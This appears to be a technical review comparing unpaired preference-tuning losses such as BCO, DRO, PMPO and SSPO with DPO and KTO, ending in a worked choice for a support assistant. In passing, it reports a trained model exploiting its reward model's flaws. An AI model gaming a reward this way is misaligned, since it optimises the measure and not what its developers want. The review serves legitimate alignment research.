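$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma\big(\beta s(y) - \delta\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ -\,w(x)\,\log \sigma\big(\delta - \beta s(y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

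The weight w(x) depends on the prompt and equals 1 when both labels cover the same prompts.

To see how this relates to DPO, take a pair and let a be the preferred answer's distance above δ and b the other answer's distance below it. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^−(a+b)), and δ drops out of the sum a + b. The classifier's loss on the two answers is

$$\log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})\big] = \log\big(1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}\big)$$

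The classifier loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so a low classifier loss guarantees a low DPO loss. The sum of the two extra terms is smallest when a equals b, which happens when δ is halfway between the two answers' scaled rewards. If the scaled rewards are 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.13, and the classifier loss is 1.36 with δ at 0 and 0.63 with δ at 2.

Unpaired data has no second answer for computing a midpoint, so Jung and colleagues average the scaled implied rewards of all desirable answers, do the same for the undesirable ones, and set δ halfway between the two averages. They smooth δ with a moving average, while KTO's estimate comes from mismatched prompts and answers and can't fall below zero. The midpoint is also less affected by unbalanced labels than a plain batch average. In the earlier batch with one desirable answer at +10 and ten undesirable ones at −10, the plain average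 was −8.2, while the midpoint is 0.

However, if the implied rewards of both groups fall by the same amount, the midpoint δ falls with them and the loss doesn't change. As with DPO, a developer has to watch the desirable answers' implied reward separately. The loss also has DPO's shape rather than KTO's, so it gives nearly full weight to a wrong label on an answer that the model ranks confidently. This shape did much worse than KTO's in the ablation by Ethayarajh and colleagues, although they tested it with KTO's reference point, not the midpoint.

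### When the two labels come from different prompts

If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up will be on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down on coding prompts, so a classifier can predict the label from the topic alone. The weight w(x) corrects for this. It is the estimated probability that a prompt like x comes from the thumbs-up data, divided by the probability that it comes from the thumbs-down data. A complaint about a coding prompt with a 20% chance of coming from the thumbs-up data gets a weight of 0.25, and a complaint about a writing prompt with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4. Jung and colleagues estimate the probabilities with a small text-embedding model and eight logistic regressions, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

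The formula assumes equal numbers of the two labels. If a developer has ten times as many complaints as thumbs-up and averages the loss over each group separately, they need to multiply the weights by ten.

The weights also make complaints count least on the topics where the model fails most often, and those may be the complaints the developer most wants to act on. Jung and colleagues instead left the complaints unweighted and put the inverse weight on the thumbs-up. This gave the best result of any method on one of their three datasets but did worse than no weighting on another, so it is unclear which approach is best.

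Their most telling experiment took desirable answers mainly from ShareGPT prompts and undesirable answers mainly from FLAN prompts. When only a quarter of the records came from prompts with both labels, KTO and the unweighted classifier did worse than the starting model on the FLAN prompts, while the weighted classifier did better.

They also simulated user feedback by calling an UltraFeedback answer desirable if its helpfulness score was 5, the maximum, and undesirable otherwise. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on these labels won the following share of comparisons against GPT-3.5 Turbo:

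| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Classifier loss only | 12.18% |
| With the midpoint reference point | 13.75% |
| With the prompt weights | 14.84% |
| With both, one logistic regression | 14.60% |
| With both, eight logistic regressions | 16.16% |

The differences between rows are small and reported without margins of error. The paper's text gives 21.59% and 25.09% for the last two rows, which contradicts its table. The full method depends on good weights, since when they came from a single logistic regression, the two corrections together did no better than the weights alone.

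### Direct Reward Optimisation

The midpoint in BCO is one number for all prompts, although some prompts are harder to answer well than others. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, learn a separate baseline for every prompt. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), starts from the same formula for the best model as DPO, with r as the answer's score and τ in place of β. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

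$$r(x,y) - V(x) = \tau\, s(y), \qquad V(x) = \tau \log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant that cancels when DPO compares two answers. DRO has only one answer to work with, so it trains a second network to estimate V(x) and asks each answer to satisfy the equation by itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big( r(x,y) - V(x) - \tau\, s(y) \big)^2$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model writes equally often. One has a score of 1 and the other 0, and τ = 1. Then Z is (e + 1)/2 = 1.86 and V is 0.62. The implied reward should be 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 for the good answer, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%, and −0.62 for the bad answer, which lowers its probability to 27%. Once V is known, each answer's target depends only on that answer's score.

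A squared loss fits the average label, so contradictory labels have a different effect than in KTO. If 60% of people mark A desirable and 40% mark B desirable, the best gap in implied reward is 0.2/τ, so the model writes A 55% of the time at τ = 1 and 88% at τ = 0.1. KTO with equal weights keeps pushing towards A in both cases. But the squared loss doesn't protect against a wrong label, because the push grows with the disagreement between the label and the model.

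The difficulty is learning V. Richemond and colleagues prove that the loss has a single optimum if the data covers every answer the reference model could write, but real unpaired data often has only one answer per prompt. A large enough value network could then memorise each label as V(x), which would bring the loss to zero without changing the language model. The method works only to the extent that the network has to generalise across prompts instead of memorising labels. They tested it on UltraFeedback, which has several answers per prompt, so their results don't show how serious this problem is for thumbs-up logs.

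In their tests, the method worked much better when the value network was separate from the language model. The trained model beat its starting point 76.6% of the time with two networks and 55.5% with shared parameters. A second network adds considerably to the memory and computing that training needs. A less demanding version without one also beat the starting model but was less competitive.

An LLM judge preferred DRO's answers to KTO's 63.4% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The comparison was uneven because DRO trained on UltraFeedback's numerical scores, while KTO used only whether a score was above the batch average. KTO also did best at the highest of the three β values tried, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks at small scale. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning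 Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that DRO can't make efficient use of separate scores for the steps of a solution, because it scores each answer as a whole.

### Training on undesirable answers alone

Some developers have only complaints or flagged answers. The obvious loss is the log-probability of each undesirable answer, which training then drives down, but this loss has no lower limit. The push on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, whereas in unlikelihood training it gets weaker. The loss is also the same whether the lost probability goes to a good answer or to gibberish. Undesirable answers consist mostly of ordinary words, so pushing those words down hard damages the model's other text.

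Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, add the model's own answers as an anchor. They had a reason to avoid the desirable answers in safety datasets, many of which turned out to be toxic themselves. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization, samples K answers to each prompt and compares their average implied reward with that of the undesirable answer. With the settings they used, the loss is

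$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big( \frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} s(y_i) \; - \; \alpha\, s(y_l) \Big)$$

Here y_l is the undesirable answer, the y_i are the model's own answers, and α and β are both 0.1. If the model's own answers have an average implied reward of 1 and the undesirable answer has an implied reward of −9, the loss is 0.31. If the model's own answers have also fallen to −9, the loss is back at its starting value of 0.69, so making all text less likely no longer reduces it.

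Averaging over 11 samples also reduces the effect of any one bad sample. The method still compares answers to the same prompt, so it is closer to DPO with generated winners than to KTO. However, people only have to label the undesirable answers.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 14,000 prompts from a safety dataset. Reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers beat Alpaca's.

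| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Win rate against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | not applicable |
| Gradient ascent on undesirable answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.13% |
| Their loss without the model's own answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.32% |
| DPO on the same data as the full method | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40% |
| Their loss, own answers sampled without instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.81% |
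| Full method | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82% |

Duan and colleagues describe the gradient ascent result as catastrophic unlearning, but the model appears to have barely changed. Its harmfulness and helpfulness stayed close to Alpaca's, as did its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test (38.63 against 38.61). A low win rate would be expected if most comparisons were ties.

The fifth row matters more to a developer. The researchers got the anchor answers by prompting the model with instructions, including moral ones. Without those instructions, the method hardly reduced harmfulness, so most of the benefit depends on the model already being able to write a harmless answer when told to. The training makes that behaviour the default.

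The full method also reduced helpfulness somewhat, and complaints alone can't restore it. With a different model, Phi-3-mini, adding good answers that GPT-4o had checked to the training barely changed harmfulness (from −15.13 to −15.35) but raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78.

### The KL term on negatives

Generated answers are one kind of anchor. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, show that a KL penalty does the same job and that it follows from the goal itself. Suppose a share z of the reference model's answers to a prompt are undesirable. A natural target is the reference model with those answers removed and the rest scaled up. Training towards it means maximising the average log-probability of the good answers. That average equals the average over all answers, minus z times the average over the undesirable ones,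 divided by 1 − z. Apart from a constant, the average over all answers is the negative of the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one. Multiplying through by (1 − z)/z leaves

$$\text{maximise} \quad -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{undesirable}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \; - \; \frac{1}{z}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The KL penalty substitutes for the good answers that the developer doesn't have. It puts the reference model first in the divergence, the reverse of the order in RLHF, so it penalises the trained model for giving low probability to anything the reference model would write.

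For desirable answers, the same reasoning gives maximum likelihood with no penalty. The combined method, PMPO, weights desirable answers by α, undesirable ones by 1 − α, and the KL term by β, which the developer sets once for all prompts. Suppose the reference model writes a good answer 50% of the time, a fair one 30% and a bad one 20%, and the only label marks the bad one undesirable, so α = 0. The table shows the best model for each β.

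| KL weight β | Good | Fair | Bad | Does the objective have a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any split | any split | 0% | no |
| 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | no |
| 5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | yes |
| 10 | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | yes |

The exact weight is 1/z, which is 5 here. With a smaller weight, the objective keeps improving as the bad answer's probability approaches zero, so training never stops lowering that probability. In a neural network, this also affects other answers. With a larger weight, the bad answer keeps some probability.

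Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that β has to exceed 1 − α for stable training. Since z can't exceed 1, the derivation allows no lower weight, and 1 − α is enough only if nearly all of the reference model's answers are undesirable. In their experiments half of the sampled answers were undesirable, which gives an exact weight of 2, the value they used when training on undesirable answers alone. A developer whose model rarely fails needs a larger weight.

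They recommend computing the KL term in closed form, by comparing the two models' full next-token distributions at every position of answers generated by the reference model. Storing a single log-probability per answer, as KTO allows, is therefore not enough. If the labelled answers came from another source, the developer has to generate separate answers from the reference model for this term.

Their evidence that the term is necessary is stronger than Duan and colleagues' result for gradient ascent. In simulated control tasks, training on undesirable actions without the term could quickly lead to collapse. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model, rather than a person, labelled the two it scored highest as desirable and the other two as undesirable. Training on either label alone raised the reward, and training on both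 raised it fastest. But the version trained on both was also the quickest to exploit the reward model's flaws, and midway through training its win rate against the base model, as judged by GPT-4, started to fall.

A robot-stacking test came closer to unpaired feedback because each situation had only one label, accept or reject. A policy trained to imitate all 140,000 recorded episodes earned a reward of 24. Adding accepted actions from 40,000 of those episodes raised the reward to 26, adding rejected actions raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built this dataset to make the effect strong.

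### Using a few pairs to label the rest

All the methods so far need a label on every answer except those generated during training. Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), from the paper by Lee and colleagues cited earlier for its labelling prices, also uses answers with no feedback, such as question-and-answer data written for supervised fine-tuning. It needs a small set of pairs to get started.

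1. Score every answer by its average log-probability per token under the model being trained, multiplied by β. There is no reference model.
2. Estimate how the scores of winning answers and of losing answers are distributed in the pairs, and choose the threshold that misclassifies the fewest.
3. Mark each unlabelled answer as winning if its score is above the threshold and losing if it is below.
4. Train on the pairs with a DPO-like loss, and on the unlabelled answers as if each had competed against an imaginary answer scored exactly at the threshold.

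The weight on the pairs starts at 1 and decays to their share of the data. With 1,000 pairs and 9,000 unlabelled answers, it ends at 0.1.

Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold separating every winner from every loser exists with high probability, but the proof assumes a large gap between the two groups' average scores. For a 95% guarantee with 1,000 pairs, it requires the average winner to score about 9.2 standard deviations above the average loser, if both groups vary equally. When the averages are one standard deviation apart, the best threshold mislabels about 31% of answers. The labels also come from the model's own probabilities, so an answer in a style familiar to the model is more likely to count as winning. An expert's unusual but correct answer may fall below the threshold, and training then makes the model less likely to produce it.

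The paper reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with SSPO on 1% of UltraFeedback consistently beat strong baselines trained on 10% of it. SSPO used fewer labels but not less data, because it also learned from the unlabelled answers.

### One person's writing against everyone else's

To personalize a model, Ma and colleagues treat other people's writing as undesirable and apply the correction described earlier to the classifier loss that BCO uses.

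The correction subtracts α times the loss that the person's own writing would have if labelled undesirable, and that loss grows as the model gets better at the person's style. If it reaches 3.5 in the earlier example, the remainder is 0.9 − 1.05 = −0.15, and from then on a flexible model could lower its total loss indefinitely by overfitting to that person. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues replace any negative remainder with zero.

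They also keep separate moving averages of the implied reward for the person's writing and for everyone else's, and use the midpoint as the reference point. They argue that BCO's reference point drifts towards the larger group when the data are unbalanced. But BCO's formula already gives the two groups equal weight, so the gain more likely comes from steadier estimates for the rarer group, which may have only one or two records in each batch.

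Ma and colleagues report that the method consistently beat its baselines, including KTO and BCO, on five tasks such as writing reviews and headlines. They scored outputs by word overlap with what the person wrote, which rewards imitating style but doesn't show whether people would prefer the results.

### Data, reference points and risks

| Method | Data it needs | What it measures an answer against | Main risk |
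|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Classifier Optimization | Desirable and undesirable answers | Midpoint of the two groups' average implied rewards | Wrong labels keep nearly full weight, and the prompt weights play down complaints on weak topics |
| Direct Reward Optimisation | Answers with a score or a binary label, ideally several per prompt | A learned value for each prompt | With one answer per prompt, the value network can absorb the labels |
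| Distributional dispreference optimization | Undesirable answers, plus the model's own samples | Average implied reward of those samples | Little gain if the model can't already write better answers, and some loss of helpfulness |
| PMPO | Desirable answers, undesirable answers or both | None, but a KL penalty ties the model to the reference model | Unstable on undesirable answers if the penalty is too weak |
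| Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization | A few pairs and many unlabelled answers | Score threshold estimated from the pairs | The model reinforces its own labelling mistakes |
| Ma and colleagues' personalization method | One person's writing and other people's | Midpoint of two separate moving averages | A wrong estimate of the overlap penalises shared skills |

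## Comparing paired and unpaired training

DPO can't train on single labels, but KTO can train on pairs once they are split into single labels, so almost every published experiment comparing the two methods trains both on the same pairs. These experiments show which loss makes better use of existing pairs, but not whether the developer should have collected pairs at all.

### KTO's original results

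Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT with each method for one pass over UltraFeedback. In one KTO run, they kept only one answer from each pair, which halved the data. TydiQA, the only test in the table that is new here, contains questions in several languages.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
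| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO, both answers | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

KTO did much better than DPO on school mathematics (GSM8K), hard reasoning (BBH) and open-ended answers (AlpacaEval). The two were almost equal on MMLU and HumanEval. On TydiQA, KTO scored lower than DPO and 5 points below the starting model. If GSM8K had 200 questions, as seems likely from the scores, DPO answered 80 correctly and KTO 107. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time.

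DPO barely changed the starting model's scores on most of these tests, so the gap may be due as much to a weak DPO run as to a strong KTO run. Both runs used DPO's default learning rate, which should have favoured DPO.

KTO may also have had more updates than DPO. Each pair becomes two records for KTO, so if both methods use batches of 32 records, one pass over n pairs gives DPO n/32 updates and KTO twice as many. When KTO trains on only one answer per prompt, the counts are equal and its lead on GSM8K shrinks from 13.5 points to 10, so extra updates explain only a small part of the lead.

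The same paper compared the methods on older models, Llama with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters and Pythia with 1.4 to 12 billion. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against reference answers from the training datasets. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO at all three Llama sizes, significantly at 7 and 30 billion, but there was no significant difference on Pythia. With fine-tuning first, the two methods performed about equally at every size.

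The reason seems to be length. Without fine-tuning, models trained with DPO rambled and sometimes invented whole conversations, and the judge's instructions included conciseness as a criterion. KTO kept answers at roughly their original length. This is a good argument for KTO for developers who want to skip fine-tuning, but most don't skip it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers before training Llama 7B with KTO, and the model still did better than one trained with DPO on complete pairs. This was a weak test, though, because none of the preference methods they tested improved much on supervised fine-tuning alone at 7 billion parameters and below.

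The last test used Mistral 7B and OpenAssistant, a dataset with several answers to many prompts. Keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the training data.

| Model | Win rate against reference answers, GPT-4 as judge | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.0% | 56.3–63.7% |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2% | 61.6–68.8% |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% | 59.5–66.7% |
| Mistral's own instruction-tuned model | 62.1% | 59.0–65.2% |

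Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the one-answer version of KTO as outperforming DPO, but all four intervals overlap, so it is fairer to say that KTO matched DPO with 28% of the data. Even when KTO used all the answers, they report no significant difference from DPO under this judge.

The gap was larger with human judges. Annotators preferred KTO's answers to the reference answers in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, and DPO's in 62.1% of another 214. The confidence intervals for these two rates also overlap slightly, but a test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the paper reports the difference as significant. This is the strongest result in KTO's favour, although it comes from one model and one dataset, and nobody compared KTO's answers with DPO's directly.

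### Results from other researchers

Other groups usually include KTO as a baseline for their own methods. They have no stake in whether KTO beats DPO, but they also have little reason to tune either carefully.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trained three models for one pass over UltraFeedback and measured each method's win rate against a DPO model trained for the same time, so 50% means a draw with DPO. Their own method compares each pair's gap in implied reward with a running average to guess whether the label is right, reversed or close to a tie. Depending on the guess, it trains mostly with ordinary DPO, with DPO on the swapped label, or with a penalty on any wide gap. When the implied rewards strongly contradict a label, this method reverses the label, whereas KTO reduces its influence on training.

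The table averages their win rates over seven test sets. ROPO, another method for noisy pairs, combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 49.0% | 56.7% | 50.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 46.3% | 46.4% | 45.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.8% | 51.1% | 47.4% |
| ROPO | 51.3% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2% | 59.4% | 63.3% |

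KTO beat DPO in 11 of the 21 combinations of model and test set, six of them on Phi-2. It lost on prompts from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data with all three models, by 4 to 6 points. Two of the test sets have only 80 questions each, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points, so many of the individual results are inconclusive. The averages suggest a small advantage for KTO at best. A developer who has pairs and suspects noise would have done better here with methods that correct or filter the pairs, though the figures for PLC-DPO come from its designers.

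KTO and DPO results are even closer on code. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) ran candidate programs against tests, then trained DPO on pairs of one passing and one failing program, and KTO on programs from the same pool, each labeled pass or fail. Of the seven scores reported for one set of models, KTO was ahead on five and DPO on two, and no gap exceeded 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tests naturally label each program individually, so KTO's advantage here is practical. It can use prompts for which every program passed or every program failed, which DPO has to drop.

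*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) ranks ten preference methods and the starting model by MT-Bench score. KTO averaged 8.78 over four models and placed tenth, while DPO averaged 9.05 and tied for third. Nearly all of the difference comes from Mistral 7B, where KTO scored 7.9 and DPO scored 8.9. On the other three models, KTO averaged 9.07 and DPO averaged 9.10, so KTO may have had the wrong settings on Mistral 7B.

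KTO can also be hard to train. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, the English spoken in Singapore, found that rewards and gradients were unstable with KTO. The researchers suspected the reference point was the cause and modified the loss.

### The data can matter more than the loss

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested models that learned preferences on one kind of text and then wrote another. For summarization, the models learned from human preferences on Reddit posts and were tested on news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the summary from Llama 3.1 8B to a human-written reference.

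| Fine-tuning data | Preference data | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reddit | 58.1% | 41.0% |
| Reddit | Reddit | 38.3% | 51.1% |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 68.5% | 55.4% |
| News | Reddit | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| News, written by a larger model | News, with the larger model's summary as the preferred answer | 78.5% | 83.0% |

Each method wins by a wide margin in some rows. KTO was 17 points behind without fine-tuning, the situation in which Ethayarajh and colleagues found it strongest. The spread within each column is much larger, at about 40 points, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of adaptation data often matters more than the loss. However, they also found that models trained on the larger model's text, as in the last row, produced much less varied answers.

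The same study compared KTO and DPO on giving helpful answers to engineering questions, using five data setups and two models. Each method did better in five of the ten comparisons, and every gap was under 4 points. The judge was imperfect but usable. On a sample of 60 questions from each of two forums, it agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, while people agreed with each other 69% to 77%.

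### What a judge's taste for length does to the ranking

Lee and colleagues included both methods as baselines for their semi-supervised approach and scored every model on AlpacaEval by win rate, both raw and corrected for length. These scores are from models trained on 10% of each dataset, which is 6,113 pairs for UltraFeedback, 10,935 for medicine and 1,255 for business.

| Data and model | DPO, raw | KTO, raw | DPO, corrected | KTO, corrected |
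|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral | 13.6 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 | 13.7 | 18.2 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Medicine, Mistral | 7.2 | 15.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Medicine, Llama 3 | 6.2 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| Business, Mistral | 6.8 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Business, Llama 3 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

With a Mistral model on medicine, KTO's raw win rate is more than double DPO's, but the correction removes the whole lead. Including the runs on 1% of the data, KTO leads in all 12 raw comparisons and 9 of the 12 corrected ones. Most of the corrected gaps are under one percentage point, while the margin of error on a 15% win rate is about 2.5 points. KTO's lead holds up best on Llama 3 after the correction.

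On Mistral, the semi-supervised method trained on 1% of UltraFeedback beats strong baselines trained on 10%, but on Llama 3 it scored 14.8 after correction, below KTO's 16.7. The earlier claim that it consistently beats these baselines therefore doesn't hold on both models.

### Tests with known noise or known cycles

If KTO's advantage comes from tolerating bad labels, it should grow as a researcher adds more of them. There is little published evidence on this. *SeaPO* (2025) compares DPO and KTO on pairs in which both answers might be correct, and then on new pairs with extra errors written into the answers. On the original pairs, DPO's results fluctuated while KTO's improved modestly. With the added errors, DPO gained almost 4 points and KTO did better still. Because the labels never changed, the experiment measures the effect of clearer differences between answers and doesn't test tolerance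 of bad labels. It's a little surprising that KTO did better with two correct answers, since splitting such a pair always marks one of them undesirable.

Cho and colleagues flipped labels on purpose and added ties to check that their method still sorted pairs correctly. Lee and colleagues flipped labels in a toy task in which the shorter word was always the preferred answer, and compared their method with DPO and two other paired losses. With half of the labels flipped, their method still reached 75.7% accuracy from ten pairs. Labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, so the accuracy must have come from something else, perhaps the model's existing preference for short words.

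Nobody appears to have compared KTO and DPO on preference data with known cycles. In theory, the two should differ little on a balanced cycle, because KTO's updates cancel and DPO scores the three answers equally. A useful test would train each method with and without prompts whose cycles persisted after relabelling, and measure how much including them changed the answers to other prompts. Comparing overall scores would not be enough, since KTO could do better or worse for reasons unrelated to cycles.

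### What to hold equal

A test of two methods can give both the same number of comparisons, the same budget or the same computing time, and each setup measures something different. The table uses the earlier prices of $0.50 per comparison and a third of a dollar per single label.

| Held equal | DPO trains on | KTO trains on | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comparisons | 20,000 pairs | The same pairs, split into 40,000 records | Which loss suits the data I have? |
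| Annotation money ($10,000) | 20,000 pairs | 30,000 answers, each labelled separately | What should I collect next? |
| Number of answers seen | 20,000 pairs | 40,000 answers labelled separately, for about $13,300 | Which kind of label teaches more per answer? |

The head-to-head results above nearly all belong to the first row. The economic argument for unpaired feedback needs the second.

DPO and KTO can take different amounts of computing time even when they train on the same number of answers. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. For each answer, DPO runs the trained model forward and backward and the reference model forward, which is about as much work as four forward passes. KTO also runs both models forward on the mismatched answer, bringing the total to about six. Storing the reference model's outputs beforehand reduces the totals to about three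 for DPO and four for KTO.

DPO and KTO need separate learning-rate searches, because the advice to give KTO a higher rate than DPO doesn't always hold. *GAW-PO* (2026), following a recipe for a 7-billion-parameter model, used a learning rate of 2e-6 for DPO but only 1e-6 for KTO, because higher rates made KTO perform worse. If a comparison uses one rate for both methods or relies on that advice, its results may reflect the choice of rate more than the difference between the losses.

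Having more settings to tune can also give a method an advantage, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that KTO benefits from this. But on split pairs the labels are balanced, so both label weights can stay at 1. Only β and the learning rate are left to tune, as in DPO. Trying three values of each takes nine short runs per method. The developer should choose the best run on one set of prompts and report its result on another.

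The final test should compare the two models' answers side by side, correct for answer length or at least report it, and include some human judgments. It also needs about 780 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. A benchmark with 80 questions can detect only very large differences.

### How well the authors' rule holds up

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is naturally binary, especially if one label is much rarer than the other. For paired preferences, they recommend DPO when the labels are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy.

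The advice to use KTO for binary feedback is sound, mostly because DPO can't use such data without inventing pairs. The code results and the runs with one answer per prompt support it. Binary Classifier Optimization is another option, and it can correct for positive and negative labels that come from different kinds of prompt.

The advice on pairs has much weaker support. On UltraFeedback, Ethayarajh and colleagues found a large advantage for KTO, Cho and colleagues found almost none on two of three models, and Lee and colleagues found a clear one on Llama 3 and a small one on Mistral. All three used the same labels, so the noise rate can't explain these differences. The starting model, learning rate and judge are more likely explanations. Nobody has published a noise rate above which KTO outperforms paired training, so a developer can't use annotator agreement to decide between them.

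The earlier indirect evidence on KTO's symmetric loss and on reward models trained as classifiers agrees with the rule. But splitting pairs adds mistakes when most answers are good. A developer with pairs should therefore test KTO as a second candidate, though cleaning the labels will probably help more if the error rate is near 40%.

### A worked choice

Suppose a team runs a customer-support assistant and holds 10,000 pairs, with 75% agreement between annotators, and 200,000 thumbs ratings.

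At 75% agreement, between 15% and 25% of the pair labels are wrong. The noise curve that Gao and colleagues measured is shallow in this range, so the pairs are usable as they are. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, they are worth 2,500 to 5,000 clean pairs.

The thumbs look far more valuable. Suppose 150,000 are up and 50,000 are down, and relabelling 200 of each shows that 10% of the thumbs-up and 40% of the thumbs-down are wrong. The same rule makes them worth about 98,000 clean labels. But the rule assumes random errors, and these aren't random. Customers press thumbs-down because a refund was refused, and thumbs-up because the assistant agreed with them. The thumbs-up are also on answers the current model already writes, so it can learn little from them.

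The team would then work through these steps:

1. Draw 800 prompts at random from all traffic, including conversations that nobody rated, and keep them for the final test. Write separate tests for factual accuracy and sycophancy.
2. Set aside 1,000 pairs for tuning and train DPO on the other 9,000, with nine short runs to choose β and the learning rate. This model is the baseline.
3. Split the same 9,000 pairs and train KTO, again with nine short runs. If about 80% of the assistant's answers are good, splitting mislabels about 34% of the records even with perfect annotators, so DPO is the likelier winner. The nearest published case, the 10,935 medical pairs, gave a draw on one model and a clear KTO win on the other, so the run is worth its small cost.
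4. Filter the thumbs. Suppose that removing complaints that apply to one customer only leaves 30,000 thumbs-down, and that a new check finds 15% of them wrong. With 150,000 thumbs-up and λ_D at 1, λ_U should be between 3.3 and 5.
5. Take the better model from the pairs, use it as the reference model, and train it further with KTO on the filtered thumbs. A β between 0.1 and 0.5 limits how far the thumbs can move it.
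6. Have annotators compare the new model with the model from the pairs on the 800 test prompts, without knowing which is which. At $0.50 each, this costs $400.

With 800 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. If the model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings wins 54% of them, the gain is probably real but small, and the team should release that model only if accuracy and sycophancy have not got worse. If it wins 51%, the test has not detected a gain, and the team should release the model trained on pairs.

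The result can also guide how the team spends its next $10,000. If the filtered thumbs ratings helped, the team could pay annotators to label 30,000 single answers against a written standard. This would also provide a comparison of paired and unpaired training at equal cost, which the published studies lack. If the ratings didn't help, it would be safer to buy another 20,000 comparisons on the topics where the assistant does worst.
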